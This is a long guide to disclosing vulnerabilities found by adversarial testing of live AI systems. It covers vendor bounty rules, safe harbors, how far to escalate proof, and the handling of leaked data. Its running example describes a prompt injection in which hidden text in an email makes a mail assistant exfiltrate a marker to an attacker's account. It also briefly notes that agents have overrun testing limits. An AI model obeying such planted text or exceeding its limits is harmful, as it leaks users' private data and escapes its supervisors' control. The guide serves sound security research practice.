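# Disclosing vulnerabilities found by adversarial testing of production AI systems: what to record, whom to tell, how far to go

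## What disclosure means for flaws found in running AI systems

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a weakness in a system, first to whoever can repair it and usually, later, to the public. Software security has had customs for this for about thirty years. In AI, people often find weaknesses through adversarial testing, often called red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Disclosure is more awkward for a production system, which is in live use with real users and data, than for a test copy that nobody depends on.

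In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI assistant that reads its customers' mail and can send replies. A tester opens two accounts, A and B, and puts a unique, harmless string of characters in B's mailbox as a marker. From A, the tester sends B an ordinary-looking message with hidden text instructing the assistant to find the marker and mail it to A. The tester then logs in as B and asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail. A minute later, the marker arrives in account A.

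After an attack has worked at least once, the tester has to decide how far to go. The tester can stop, repeat the trial, or check whether the same trick also fetches attachments, contacts or a stranger's mail. Security people call this last option escalation, which means exploiting a flaw further than before. The tester also has to decide what to record, knowing that a complete record of the attack is a set of instructions for carrying it out. Finally, the tester has to tell someone about the flaw and must decide whom.

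CERT/CC is a long-established coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and the affected makers. Its *Why This Guide* describes disclosure as a loop in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and who else should have it, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". This covers what to keep and whom to tell, but it starts after the vulnerability has been found, and the tester of a live AI system often has to keep attacking for a while to know what they have found.

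### The basic terms

A flaw is any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a safety, security or other policy of an AI system, even an unwritten one. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition for an open-source tool that prepares and forwards flaw reports. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to cause harm. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred.

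People who file through FLARE-AI first say whether the flaw has already harmed people, rights, property or infrastructure, which separates an incident from a vulnerability. In the mail test it has not, because the tester owns both mailboxes and the marker has no value. If the assistant had forwarded a stranger's payslip, the tester would be reporting an incident they had caused.

This section uses "flaw" because "vulnerability" is often defined too narrowly to cover every serious problem in an AI system. CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, accepts only weaknesses that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that many serious reports of bias in AI models don't meet that definition. The mail assistant's behaviour does, because a message leaves a mailbox it should have stayed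 in, which breaches confidentiality.

The payload is the exact input that triggers the flaw, including any files, hidden text and earlier turns of the conversation. In the example, it is the entire message from A, including its formatting, not just the sentence that the tester thinks triggered the flaw. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw exists and that someone can trigger it. In the example, it is the payload together with the marker's arrival in the wrong account.

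### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The mail attack is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if its user had given the instruction. A milder case would be a recipe page with an instruction in white type to end every summary with the word "marmalade". If a user asks an assistant to summarize the page and the summary ends with that word, the page's author has influenced the summary without the user's consent.

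A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its maker's rules forbid. Suppose a homework chatbot's maker forbids even mild swearing, and a pupil gets it to say "damn" by asking for pirate dialogue. The pupil is the user and is working against the maker's rules directly, without a third party slipping anything into the input.

Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using the term for jailbreaks. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, which counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else. However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of AI security risks, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection.

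Whether a tester calls a flaw a prompt injection or a jailbreak can affect whether the vendor accepts the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and counted which kinds of flaw they accept. Of 14 mentions of prompt injection, 10 put it in scope, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to fix fully. These counts are small, since only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI flaws at all. Still, a tester who writes "jailbreak" at the top of the mail-assistant report invites an undeserved rejection, because a stranger's message caused data to leave account B.

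### Who is doing the testing

An employee tests under the employer's internal rules and answers, through a manager, to the team that owns the product. Employees may have access that nobody outside gets, such as logs, source code or a private copy of the system, but working at the company does not in itself give them permission to attack its live service. Their duties also extend beyond the company's own products. When Microsoft changed its approach to disclosure in 2010, it applied the new rules to flaws that its staff found in other companies' software, and Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure From Philosophy to Practice* (2011) announced an internal corporate policy on the subject.

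Contractors work under a contract that should name the systems they may attack. It makes them answerable to the client and may restrict what they publish. Organised red teaming usually happens under such a contract. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe it as structured testing, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. They warn that it is only for show unless there is a process for turning findings into fixes and checking those fixes. A contractor who gives a list of successful attacks to a client without that process has achieved little.

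Outside researchers have no employer or client in the matter. The law and the vendor's public policy, if one exists, determine what they may do, and they often answer to a university as well. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the vendors had no public reporting channel, while 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reports of qualifying flaws. Safe harbor, an organisation's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research done under its rules, appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the rest.

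An AI agent, meaning a model that a person sets to attack a system with some independence, has no permission of its own and cannot be held accountable. Whoever launches it is responsible for what it does, and it may do no more than that person may do. An agent can follow one success with a hundred further attempts before its supervisor has read about that success, so the supervisor has to choose the stopping point before the test starts. Vendors' policies had little on this when Piao and colleagues collected them. Among the nine vendors most welcoming to AI reports, two addressed researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to declare its use in writing a report.

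### Full disclosure, coordinated disclosure and a disputed name

People were arguing over who should hear about a flaw long before AI assistants existed. Under full disclosure, the researcher releases all the details to everyone at once. Under what the industry long called responsible disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor fixes the flaw, and the details are made public at that point or later. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) defines the two in roughly these terms.

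*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) is the best-known argument against full disclosure. Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, wrote it after a year of destructive computer worms. Code Red, Nimda and three others had all exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators need the patch but not instructions for exploiting the flaw. He gives strong evidence that worm writers copied published exploits, but weaker evidence that waiting for a fix helps, because by his own account vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, some of them a year earlier, and few users had installed them.

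Six years later Bruce Schneier replied with a different history in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. By his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and vendors called the flaws theoretical. Vendors fixed the flaws only when researchers published full details. Schneier argued that a vulnerability costs users far more than it costs the software company, until publicity raises the company's costs. He considered private reporting a good idea only as long as researchers could still threaten to publish. Schneier gives no counts, so this is one experienced observer's account. The incentive he describes is plausible enough that many researchers who report privately now set a publication deadline.

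Christey and Wysopal (2002), in the draft internet standard *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, used "responsible" to mean following a formal, repeatable process. Vendors and finders came to use the word against each other. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes vendors calling it irresponsible to publish without a patch, and finders calling it irresponsible to take so long to produce one. In 2010 a Google researcher published a Windows flaw after failing to agree a timetable with Microsoft, as SC Magazine's *Microsoft announces coordinated plan for bug reporting* recounts, and Microsoft then stopped using the word "responsible". Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) quotes Wysopal, who by then thought the word was too loaded.

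Coordinated disclosure, the term that replaced "responsible disclosure", means telling the responsible party privately first and agreeing on when to tell the public. When Microsoft changed the name, it also made one substantive change by allowing the finder and vendor to publish details before a fix is ready if attackers are already using the flaw. Otherwise the two names refer to the same practice, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* confirms.

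The vendor of a hosted AI product can repair a flaw in place when it also operates the service, as CERT/CC observes of cloud services generally. Users of the mail assistant have nothing to install, so Culp's concern about unpatched machines largely doesn't apply. Schneier's worry is, if anything, more serious, because the vendor can fix or ignore a flaw silently and outsiders will struggle to tell which it has done.

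### Where AI flaws differ from software bugs

The mail-assistant flaw should be described to its maker by its outcome, but the outcome doesn't settle how to prove the flaw or who else has it, and on both questions AI flaws differ from software flaws. Some people think AI flaws need no special treatment. On this view, which Piao and colleagues call outcome-oriented, a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database query or a language model. Vendors' policies partly support this view. Flaws that the policies defined by a broken security goal, such as unauthorised access to data, were in scope in 91% of mentions, while hallucinations were in scope in fewer than one in five.

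Outputs vary between runs. When the tester sends the same message twenty times, the marker arrives in fifteen. A recipient who tries the payload once, at that success rate, has one chance in four of seeing nothing and closing the report, and Piao and colleagues counted five vendors that gave poor reproducibility as a ground for exclusion. Intermittent bugs exist in ordinary software too, but there they are a nuisance, whereas users expect AI models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. One missed message tells its maker almost nothing, while an easy method of getting any message past the filter is worth a report. This difference weighs on what to keep, because the five failures belong in the record along with the successes. It weighs on how far to go as well: repetition that would be pointless with most software bugs is part of the proof here, and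 every repetition is another attack on a live system. (The limits on that come with permission to test.)

Models and safeguards also change without a visible version number. Cattell and colleagues note that most consumer models run behind closed interfaces, that users cannot see which version they are getting, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the maker has dealt with it. Even on a single day, one model name can cover different systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need the model, version, access route and location, since Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most reporting forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. The tester therefore has to save the date, time and access route during the test. This also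 somewhat affects how soon to report, since the flaw may no longer be reproducible a week later for reasons unrelated to the report.

One flaw may affect several makers' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models plausibly share the weakness, so the finder has to notify each maker separately. This may achieve little. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several makers of commercial language systems about an attack using invisible characters. The team heard little back, and most of the makers did not implement fixes at the time. Shared components cause the same problem in ordinary software, and coordinators there have long experience of handling it, but most of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know those coordinators existed. A finder may also be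 tempted to try the mail payload on a rival's assistant to see whether the flaw is shared, but permission to test one company's product doesn't extend to other companies' products.

Some flaws have no discrete patch. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting the line of code behind it, but fixing a model's behaviour may require retraining, a change of architecture or a narrower purpose for the product. Cattell and colleagues add that a model often has no clean boundary between an exploited and an unexploited state. This makes it harder to decide whom to tell and when, because under coordinated disclosure the time to go public is normally when the fix is released. If the fix only lowers an attack's success rate from fifteen in twenty to two in twenty, it is unclear whether that time has come. The tester also has a reason to keep the payload after the maker announces a repair, since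 somebody will have to run it again.

### The proposal for coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues concluded from differences like these that AI needs its own procedure, which they modelled on coordinated disclosure and called coordinated flaw disclosure. It starts with the model card, the document in which a maker describes a model. Their version of the card would cover the whole system and state its intent (what it is for, with measures of how well it should do it) and its scope (including known problems the maker will not fix in the coming year). The person reporting a flaw submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The maker first triages the report by checking that the samples support the claim, then judges whether the behaviour violates the stated intent and falls within scope.

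The proposal mainly changes what happens after a refusal. When a software vendor turns a finder away, the finder can do little except publish. Under the proposal, a finder refused by an AI system's maker could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the maker's confidential data and decide whether the finder's samples were fair or cherry-picked. Once the maker or the panel accepted a flaw, an automated system would keep the samples and rerun them periodically, because a later version of a model can bring an old problem back.

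The weak point is that the maker writes the card. One of the paper's example scope statements states that a model has no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. If the mail assistant had a card like that, the maker would reject the tester's report at review. Cattell and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for a task, that task comes into scope even if the card excludes it. They don't specify how many people are enough, and they let vendors decide whether to take part.

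Their definition of a flaw is therefore narrower than Longpre and colleagues'. It covers only unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so it could exclude a mail assistant that obeys hidden text, which is hardly unexpected by 2026. The narrow definition may suit a panel deciding what a maker must accept, but the broader one is safer for a tester deciding whether to report.

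## Permission to test and how far to take the proof

Before attacking a live system, a tester needs permission from its owner. Computer-crime laws often depend on whether the owner authorised the access, and the owner's security staff may have no other way to tell a test from a real attack. Outside researchers and contractors usually get permission through a public policy or a contract. Employees should get it from the owning team, the people in the organisation who can change the affected component and are responsible for it. The document that gives permission normally also limits how far the tester may go to prove a vulnerability.

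### What a scope document has to settle

A scope document should list the systems that the tester may attack and who owns each one, because the company whose brand is on a product may not run every system behind it. Microsoft's rules for security testing cover its AI services but not LinkedIn, GitHub or Activision Blizzard, which are Microsoft companies with their own reporting channels. The mail assistant may have the same problem in a less visible form if its maker rents the language model from a second company and a calendar connector from a third.

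Microsoft encourages testers to create their own accounts for attacks that cross from one account to another, as the mail tester does with accounts A and B. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer AI assistant, testers should also include "MSOBB" in the account name where they can, to identify the account as used for security research.

Methods and volume matter more than usual with AI systems because outputs vary and one success proves little. A tester who expects to send the same message twenty times needs to know that this is acceptable. The large companies' rules give no number. Microsoft forbids automated testing that generates excessive traffic, and Anthropic forbids tools that generate substantial amounts of it. Twenty messages between two of the tester's own accounts fall far below either limit, but an agent that sends thousands of variants overnight may exceed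 them. The document should also include instructions for what to do if the tester encounters someone else's data, and the name of a person who can answer questions during the test and stop it.

Published rules have often left such things out. In *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs*, Laszka, Zhao and colleagues examined the January 2016 rules of 111 bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform. Only 24 asked testers to use a test account, and five offered a staging site, a separate copy of the service to attack instead of the live one. Ten covered all three of duplicate reports, legal action and public disclosure. Programmes with longer rules resolved more bugs, though this may be because organisations that put more effort into their programmes also write longer rules. HackerOne's own guidelines told testers to review a programme's rules before submitting a report, which surprised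 Laszka and colleagues. Testers need to read the rules before they start, because testing can do harm.

Companies use "out of scope" both for what they forbid and for what they merely won't pay for. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, but it promises legal protection to people who research model behaviour under its rules and takes their findings through a separate form. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists adversarial testing of the company's models among its exclusions, then invites reports of jailbreaks and safety issues by email. It is unclear whether the policy's legal protection covers someone who finds a jailbreak. Anthropic gives an address for such questions, and a tester should ask there before starting.

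### Why employees need written rules too

Companies' public rules mostly don't cover their own employees. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* exclude current employees, anyone who left within the past six months, and contractors who need access to the corporate network. Microsoft wrote its legal protection for participants in the bounty programme, so an employee who attacks Copilot can't rely on it. Outside researchers often have employers too, and Microsoft makes them responsible for checking that their employer lets them take part.

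An internal authorisation can be half a page long. It should name the system, accounts and dates covered, the person in the owning team who agreed to the test, and the person who can stop it. Without this authorisation, an engineer on night duty who sees hidden text causing the system to extract mail from an account has to treat it as an attack, and may shut the service down for everyone.

The authorisation should also address the access employees already have. A developer on the mail assistant may be able to read its production logs to fix crashes, and those logs may hold every customer's mail. Permission to use the logs for debugging doesn't allow the developer to use them in an attack, or to search them for a customer on whom the trick would have worked.

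When the tester supervises an AI agent, the written limits should also be technical ones. The supervisor can give the agent the passwords to accounts A and B and no others, block it from sending mail to any third address, and set it to halt after the first success. An agent may misread an instruction to stay within two accounts, but it can't log in to a third without a password. (Some agents have overrun their limits all the same, which a later section takes up.)

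### What a safe harbor can and cannot promise

Microsoft has one of the more detailed safe harbors. The company promises not to pursue civil or criminal action or notify the police over accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty terms. It treats research that follows the terms as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and waives claims under US copyright law against testers who bypass technical protections. GitHub uses much the same wording.

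Such a promise binds only the company that makes it. Microsoft warns that if the research touches another company's systems, that company may still sue or call the police, in which case Microsoft would make it known that the tester had followed its policy. Google likewise cannot authorise tests of systems run by its vendors or partners, even those that carry Google's name, and it advises testers to check who registered the domain. OpenAI requires testers who attack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, to respect the terms of service of the third parties involved, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. In the mail example, the maker's promise would not prevent a complaint from the company behind the calendar connector or from a stranger whose mail the assistant had forwarded.

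A company's authorisation helps the tester, because most hacking offences centre on unauthorised access, but prosecutors still decide whether to bring charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy protects research into security flaws, and testing whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to women may not count as that. It also guides only US federal prosecutors.

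Most safe harbors depend on good faith, and usually the company alone decides whether a tester showed it. Anthropic protects a tester who "in our sole determination" made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. One of its conditions for presuming good faith is compliance with all applicable law, so the protection is weakest where the law is unclear and a tester most needs it. Microsoft also makes the decision itself, but it tells testers that having contacted the company beforehand is a significant factor.

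Policies also change. Anthropic applies the old version of its policy to flaws that testers disclosed before an update, but this doesn't cover someone who tests before an update and reports after it. Testers can easily save a dated copy of the policy on the day they test.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbor for ordinary software in 2022 that its customers could adopt. In January 2026 it announced a counterpart for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). An organisation that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and refrains from legal action. The organisation also grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid the testing, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The protection covers probing a model's behaviour and bypassing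 its safety measures, work that the Justice Department's policy may not cover. It applies only to AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, and adopting it does not open any more systems to testing.

HackerOne asks more of organisations than Anthropic or Microsoft accepts in its own policy. HackerOne says an organisation should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common practice in security research. HackerOne does not say who decides if they still disagree, so a company that remains unconvinced has the advantage. Anthropic runs its bounty on HackerOne's platform, but the bounty rules it posted in May 2026, four months after the announcement, still gave it "final and sole discretion" over good faith.

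Researchers had asked for wider protection the year before. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal with 34 authors. They argue that providers' terms of service, which may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, deter people from looking for flaws when read broadly, and that many people who find a flaw never report it. They want companies not to take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke their rules. This would shift the burden of proof to the company, since Anthropic's wording requires only that the company be unpersuaded that the researcher complied. They also want programmes to accept safety and trustworthiness flaws, not only security flaws. At about the same time, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered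 comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

The companies have said less in public. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic control outside testing more tightly than most, and that OpenAI vets and selects the members of its red-team network. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment, so their reservations have to be inferred from their rules. OpenAI argues that model safety issues are a poor fit for a bug bounty because they are not discrete bugs it can fix directly. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of disclosure to prevent harm to its customers. Neither point explains why the company should be the sole judge of good faith. A likelier reason is that a company can't foresee every way of abusing an open promise, and wants to be able to act against someone who downloads customers' data and claims it was research.

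OpenAI has since partly accommodated the researchers. In March it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme follows the rules of the company's security bounty with several additions, according to SecurityWeek.

### How far the companies let testers go

Anthropic tells testers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. They may not use data the flaw exposes or keep any data they collect. The company repeats this limit word for word in its bounty rules.

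Microsoft requires testers to report a vulnerability as soon as they identify it and prohibits any further use of it beyond the initial proof of concept. Testers may not go on to list internal files, extract secrets, run additional code or move to other machines. Under an earlier version of the company's AI bounty rules, for example, a tester could prove administrator access to a database but could not use that access to run system commands. For AI systems, Microsoft encourages attempts to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) but forbids extracting training data, model weights or customers' documents.

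The two limits differ after the first success. Under Anthropic's wording, the tester can still ask whether another step is necessary to prove the flaw. On a strict reading of Microsoft's, the proof is complete when the first marker arrives in account A, and the nineteen other trials are further use of the flaw. That reading is probably too strict. Microsoft pays only for reproducible flaws, so a tester can reasonably count repetitions of the identical attack as part of the proof. Changing the attack to fetch something new is harder to defend.

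OpenAI's security bounty limits testers to their own accounts unless the company authorises more. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete all copies. OpenAI also specifies what proof to provide of an escape from the sandbox, a sealed environment where its chatbot can run Python code. A tester who believes they have broken out must include the output of a short command that prints the operating system's name and version. The output is harmless, and OpenAI's staff can tell from it whether the code ran inside or outside the sandbox.

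OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a victim's AI agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. The mail tester's 15 successes in 20 trials would meet that threshold. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 53% to 89%, so the flaw very probably works more often than not. Eight successes in ten trials would be a higher rate but slightly weaker evidence, because the interval would extend down to 49%. The tester can stop at twenty trials, because another eighty would narrow the interval but wouldn't change whether the flaw qualifies.

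Google sorts its AI rewards by the effect of an attack. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists an example from the company's rules that closely resembles the mail test: a prompt injection that summarises a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account. A tester can produce a proof that fits this description with two accounts of their own, using one as the attacker's and the other as the victim's.

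### Deciding whether to take the next step

The companies' rules leave some room for judgement. Within those rules, a tester should stop and report unless the next step would show something the owner needs to know and that couldn't be shown more safely by using the tester's own accounts or by the owner's engineers.

"Needs" here means that the result would change what the owner does, for example by turning a rejection into an acceptance or by pointing to a different cause. The question includes the engineers because they can read the code, logs and permission settings. An outsider may have to break into a mailbox to learn whether a flaw affects it, but an engineer may be able to find out from a configuration file.

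The mail attack has four possible steps, and the tester would do well to take them in order.

In the first, a message from account A contains hidden text telling the assistant to include the marker in its summary. When the user of account B asks for a summary, the marker appears. This proves that the assistant follows instructions from a stranger, but not that the stranger can exploit this, so a recipient could dismiss the report as an odd summary. Microsoft, for example, generally doesn't pay for prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

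In the second step, the tester gets the assistant to use one of its tools harmlessly, say by creating an empty draft with the marker as its subject line. This shows the owner that the hidden text can make the assistant act as well as write. But the tester can't tell from a draft whether the assistant would ask for confirmation before sending anything, or whether a filter would block mail to an address that B has never written to.

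In the third step, the assistant finds the marker in B's mailbox and mails it to A. The system's owner needs this result because it shows that no safeguard stopped the data from leaving. The tester owns both mailboxes and has put only invented mail in B, so no real data leaks if the assistant picks the wrong message. Leaving this step to the engineers would be hardly any safer, and they may never run it if they have seen only an odd summary.

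The tester should stop after the third step. The fourth would be to aim the attack at a stranger and read their mail. The third step has already shown that the assistant will carry data out of one account into another. It doesn't show whether other customers' accounts work like B, but the engineers can check that in the code or with accounts of their own. The stranger hasn't agreed to the test, the maker's safe harbor doesn't bind them, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all forbid the fourth step in their rules. Taking it would also turn a vulnerability into an incident caused by the tester.

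The tester's accounts may differ from those of real customers. New accounts may lack a protection that business accounts have, which would make the flaw less serious than the report suggests. To check, the tester can open a trial business account and repeat the third step there, if the rules allow it, or ask the owner for a suitable test account. If neither is possible, the tester can state which type of account they used and let the engineers check whether the flaw affects others.

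Testing attachments and contacts in B's own mailbox is harder to judge. The tester could put a dummy file in B and see whether the assistant sends it, at no risk to anybody. Under Anthropic's wording, this might count as part of a reasonable proof if the severity of the flaw depended on it, but under Microsoft's it looks like further use after the initial proof. Either way, the engineers can probably tell from the assistant's permissions whether it can open attachments, so it is better to report the marker and offer the attachment test as a follow-up.

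### The pressure to prove more

Bug bounty programmes also push testers to take the proof further. GitHub now considers a report incomplete if it claims that a flaw "could lead to" some harm without demonstrating it. The company wants a working proof of concept in which the tester crosses the security boundary and shows concrete impact. It cites a sharp rise in reports that show no real impact, which it links partly to AI tools, and notes that some other programmes have shut down under the load. GitHub closes reports in categories it has listed as ineligible, which may lower the tester's reputation score on HackerOne. Anthropic's bounty rules, which also contain its "minimally required" limit, require a working proof of concept and allow the company to close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools. They let testers combine several vulnerabilities in one report where they need to chain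 them to show impact.

These demands are reasonable, and they are a reason not to stop testing too soon. A tester who stopped at the odd summary or the empty draft could report only that the flaw might lead to a leak. After the third step, the tester can report that data has left the mailbox. GitHub asks what an attacker could achieve, and the marker's arrival in account A shows this without using a stranger's mail.

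GitHub would also want to know whose decision exposed the victim, because it holds users responsible for prompt injection through content they chose to feed to an AI tool. This rule would cover an assistant that obeys a malicious file that its user sought out. The mail assistant's case is stronger, because anybody can send a message to B and its user never chose to trust this one. GitHub could reply that the user did ask for a summary of the morning's mail. The tester can strengthen the proof by making sure that B's user only makes that ordinary request and doesn't open the message or click a link. This requires no further exploitation and may also raise the reward, since Microsoft has offered a 100% bonus for Copilot prompt injections that extract a user's data without any user interaction.

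Paying by severity also tempts testers to take a proof further. According to SecurityWeek, Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in its flagship products, but at most $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. A tester who has got an assistant to extract a test marker may therefore want to see whether it would also delete mail. Microsoft's Copilot programme pays $12,000 for a critical information-disclosure flaw and $2,000 for a moderate one.

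Under the same price list, Microsoft pays ten times as much for a complete report as for an incomplete one. In every category in the table, an incomplete report of a critical flaw therefore earns less than a complete report of a moderate one. An incomplete report of a critical disclosure flaw, for example, earns $1,200. A tester who has reached the third step will often gain more by documenting it well than by going on to a fourth, and doing so doesn't risk the safe harbor.

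### The Instagram dispute of 2015

Testers find it harder to stop when they have no account they can use to show a flaw's impact. In the best-known dispute over this, in 2015, security researcher Wes Wineberg found an Instagram administration server open to the internet and a way to run his own code on it. He reported the flaw to the bug bounty program run by Facebook, which owned Instagram. He also took a list of about sixty employee accounts from the server, cracked roughly a dozen weak passwords, and reported those too.

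A configuration file on the server held keys to Instagram's storage at Amazon. The keys opened one storage area, where an old file contained a second set of keys that opened all the others. The contents included source code and the private keys behind Instagram's web certificates. Wineberg downloaded much of this, though by his own account he left users' data alone, and he reported it weeks later. Facebook offered him $2,500 for the original flaw and refused to reward the rest. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, called the head of a company for which Wineberg did contract work. Wineberg took the call as a threat. Stamos denied threatening legal action or asking for Wineberg to be fired, and said he had wanted to keep lawyers out of it.

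Wineberg argued that Facebook's published rules asked for a good-faith effort to avoid privacy violations and damage, and did not forbid what he had done. His first report described one neglected server, but his extra steps led to a second set of keys, which showed that an intruder could go from that server to nearly everything Instagram held. He thought the modest offer showed that Facebook hadn't grasped this.

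Stamos replied that the bounty programme did not authorise taking data, and that Facebook hadn't needed the data to understand or fix the flaw, since storage keys are expected to give access to storage. He also worried that if Facebook accepted this as research, it would struggle to object when the next person took far more than they needed and called that research too.

Stamos had the better argument about the data. One harmless command was enough to prove that Wineberg could run code on the server. Facebook could have tested its own employees' passwords, and its engineers could have looked up what the first keys opened. Even someone who thought it essential to follow the keys could have stopped at a list of file names. Wineberg's best point is that Facebook's engineers might have replaced the first set of keys and never found the old file containing the second set. But that was a reason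 to tell Facebook about the first set immediately and offer to trace what they opened while the company could watch and object.

Facebook is partly to blame, because it left the tester to judge how far to go and then objected to the result. Microsoft's current rules would have settled most of the dispute in advance, since they prohibit using other people's credentials, dumping secrets and moving from one system to another. A similar dispute could easily arise with an AI product, for example if hidden text made the mail assistant print an access key to its maker's document store. The tester should report that the key appeared, without trying it.

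### Reporting early and asking to continue

A tester who thinks a further step is worthwhile can report what they have and ask for permission to continue. Microsoft explicitly provides for this. It wants testers to report a vulnerability as soon as they find it, and it accepts a working exploit later. A report without an exploit may earn part of the bounty, and Microsoft may add to the payment if the exploit follows within 90 days, though it doesn't promise to. Microsoft generally pays the first person to report a flaw, so reporting early also protects the tester's claim.

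Asking for permission also helps the tester legally. Microsoft considers whether a researcher contacted it beforehand when it judges good faith, and HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before engaging in it. Inside a company, the request goes to the team that owns the system, and a supervisor running an AI agent should keep it paused until that team answers.

The request should be narrow enough to answer yes or no. The mail tester might write that a marker has moved from B to A, that attachments may follow the same route, and that one trial with a dummy file in B would show whether they do. The tester would then ask whether to run that trial or leave it to the engineers. The tester shouldn't make the original report depend on the answer, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require unconditional disclosure and withhold their safe harbor from anyone who makes threats.

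If the tester reports early, the owner may repair the flaw before the tester has shown its full effect, and may then rate it lower than it deserved. Microsoft allows one request for a re-review of severity or payment, within 30 days of the decision. The owner may also refuse permission or take a long time to reply. Anthropic commits to acknowledging reports within three business days, and Microsoft's assessments typically take about two weeks. Silence during that time isn't permission. While waiting, the tester can remind the owner and add to the written record of the trials already run, without running the attachment test.

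## Evidence that is private, dangerous or illegal to hold

Testers have good reason to save every response exactly, because a model may not give the same response twice and the tester's copy may be the only proof of what it produced. But a response can contain material the tester shouldn't keep, such as a stranger's bank details or text that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Saving a response that contains child sexual abuse material may be a crime, whatever the tester's reasons.

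In many such cases the system's owner already has the response in its logs, so the tester can leave the harmful part out of the record and tell the owner where to find it.

### Other people's data

Suppose one of the mail tester's trials had gone differently, and the marker had arrived in account A with several lines of a stranger's payslip below it. Even though the tester had used only their own accounts, they would be looking at the stranger's salary.

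The tester should stop at once, even if there are trials left to run, because sending the same message again might reveal more of the payslip or someone else's. The tester also should not scroll down to see how much has leaked or look up the name to check that the person exists, because the engineers can find out both.

Anthropic forbids testers to keep any data and wants them to mention accidental access in the vulnerability report. Under Microsoft's AI bounty rules of November 2024, a tester who finds customer data, or is unsure whether it is safe to continue, must stop and contact the bounty team. A tester could read Anthropic's rule as permission to finish the trials and mention the payslip at the end, and Microsoft's doesn't cover the copy already in account A. The safest course with any product is to follow both rules by stopping, telling the owner the same day, and keeping no copy.

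Anthropic also asks for screenshots and screen recordings as proof, and a screenshot of this trial would include the payslip. The tester can cut the payslip out of the image and leave the marker, the time and the account name visible. Software can sometimes recover blurred text, and a black box drawn over a PDF may leave the words underneath intact.

A screen recorder or an automatic backup may also have saved the payslip, and if an AI agent ran the trial, the company that hosts the agent's model may have a copy in the transcript. The tester should delete the copies they can and tell the owner about any they can't.

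### Pointing to the original in the owner's logs

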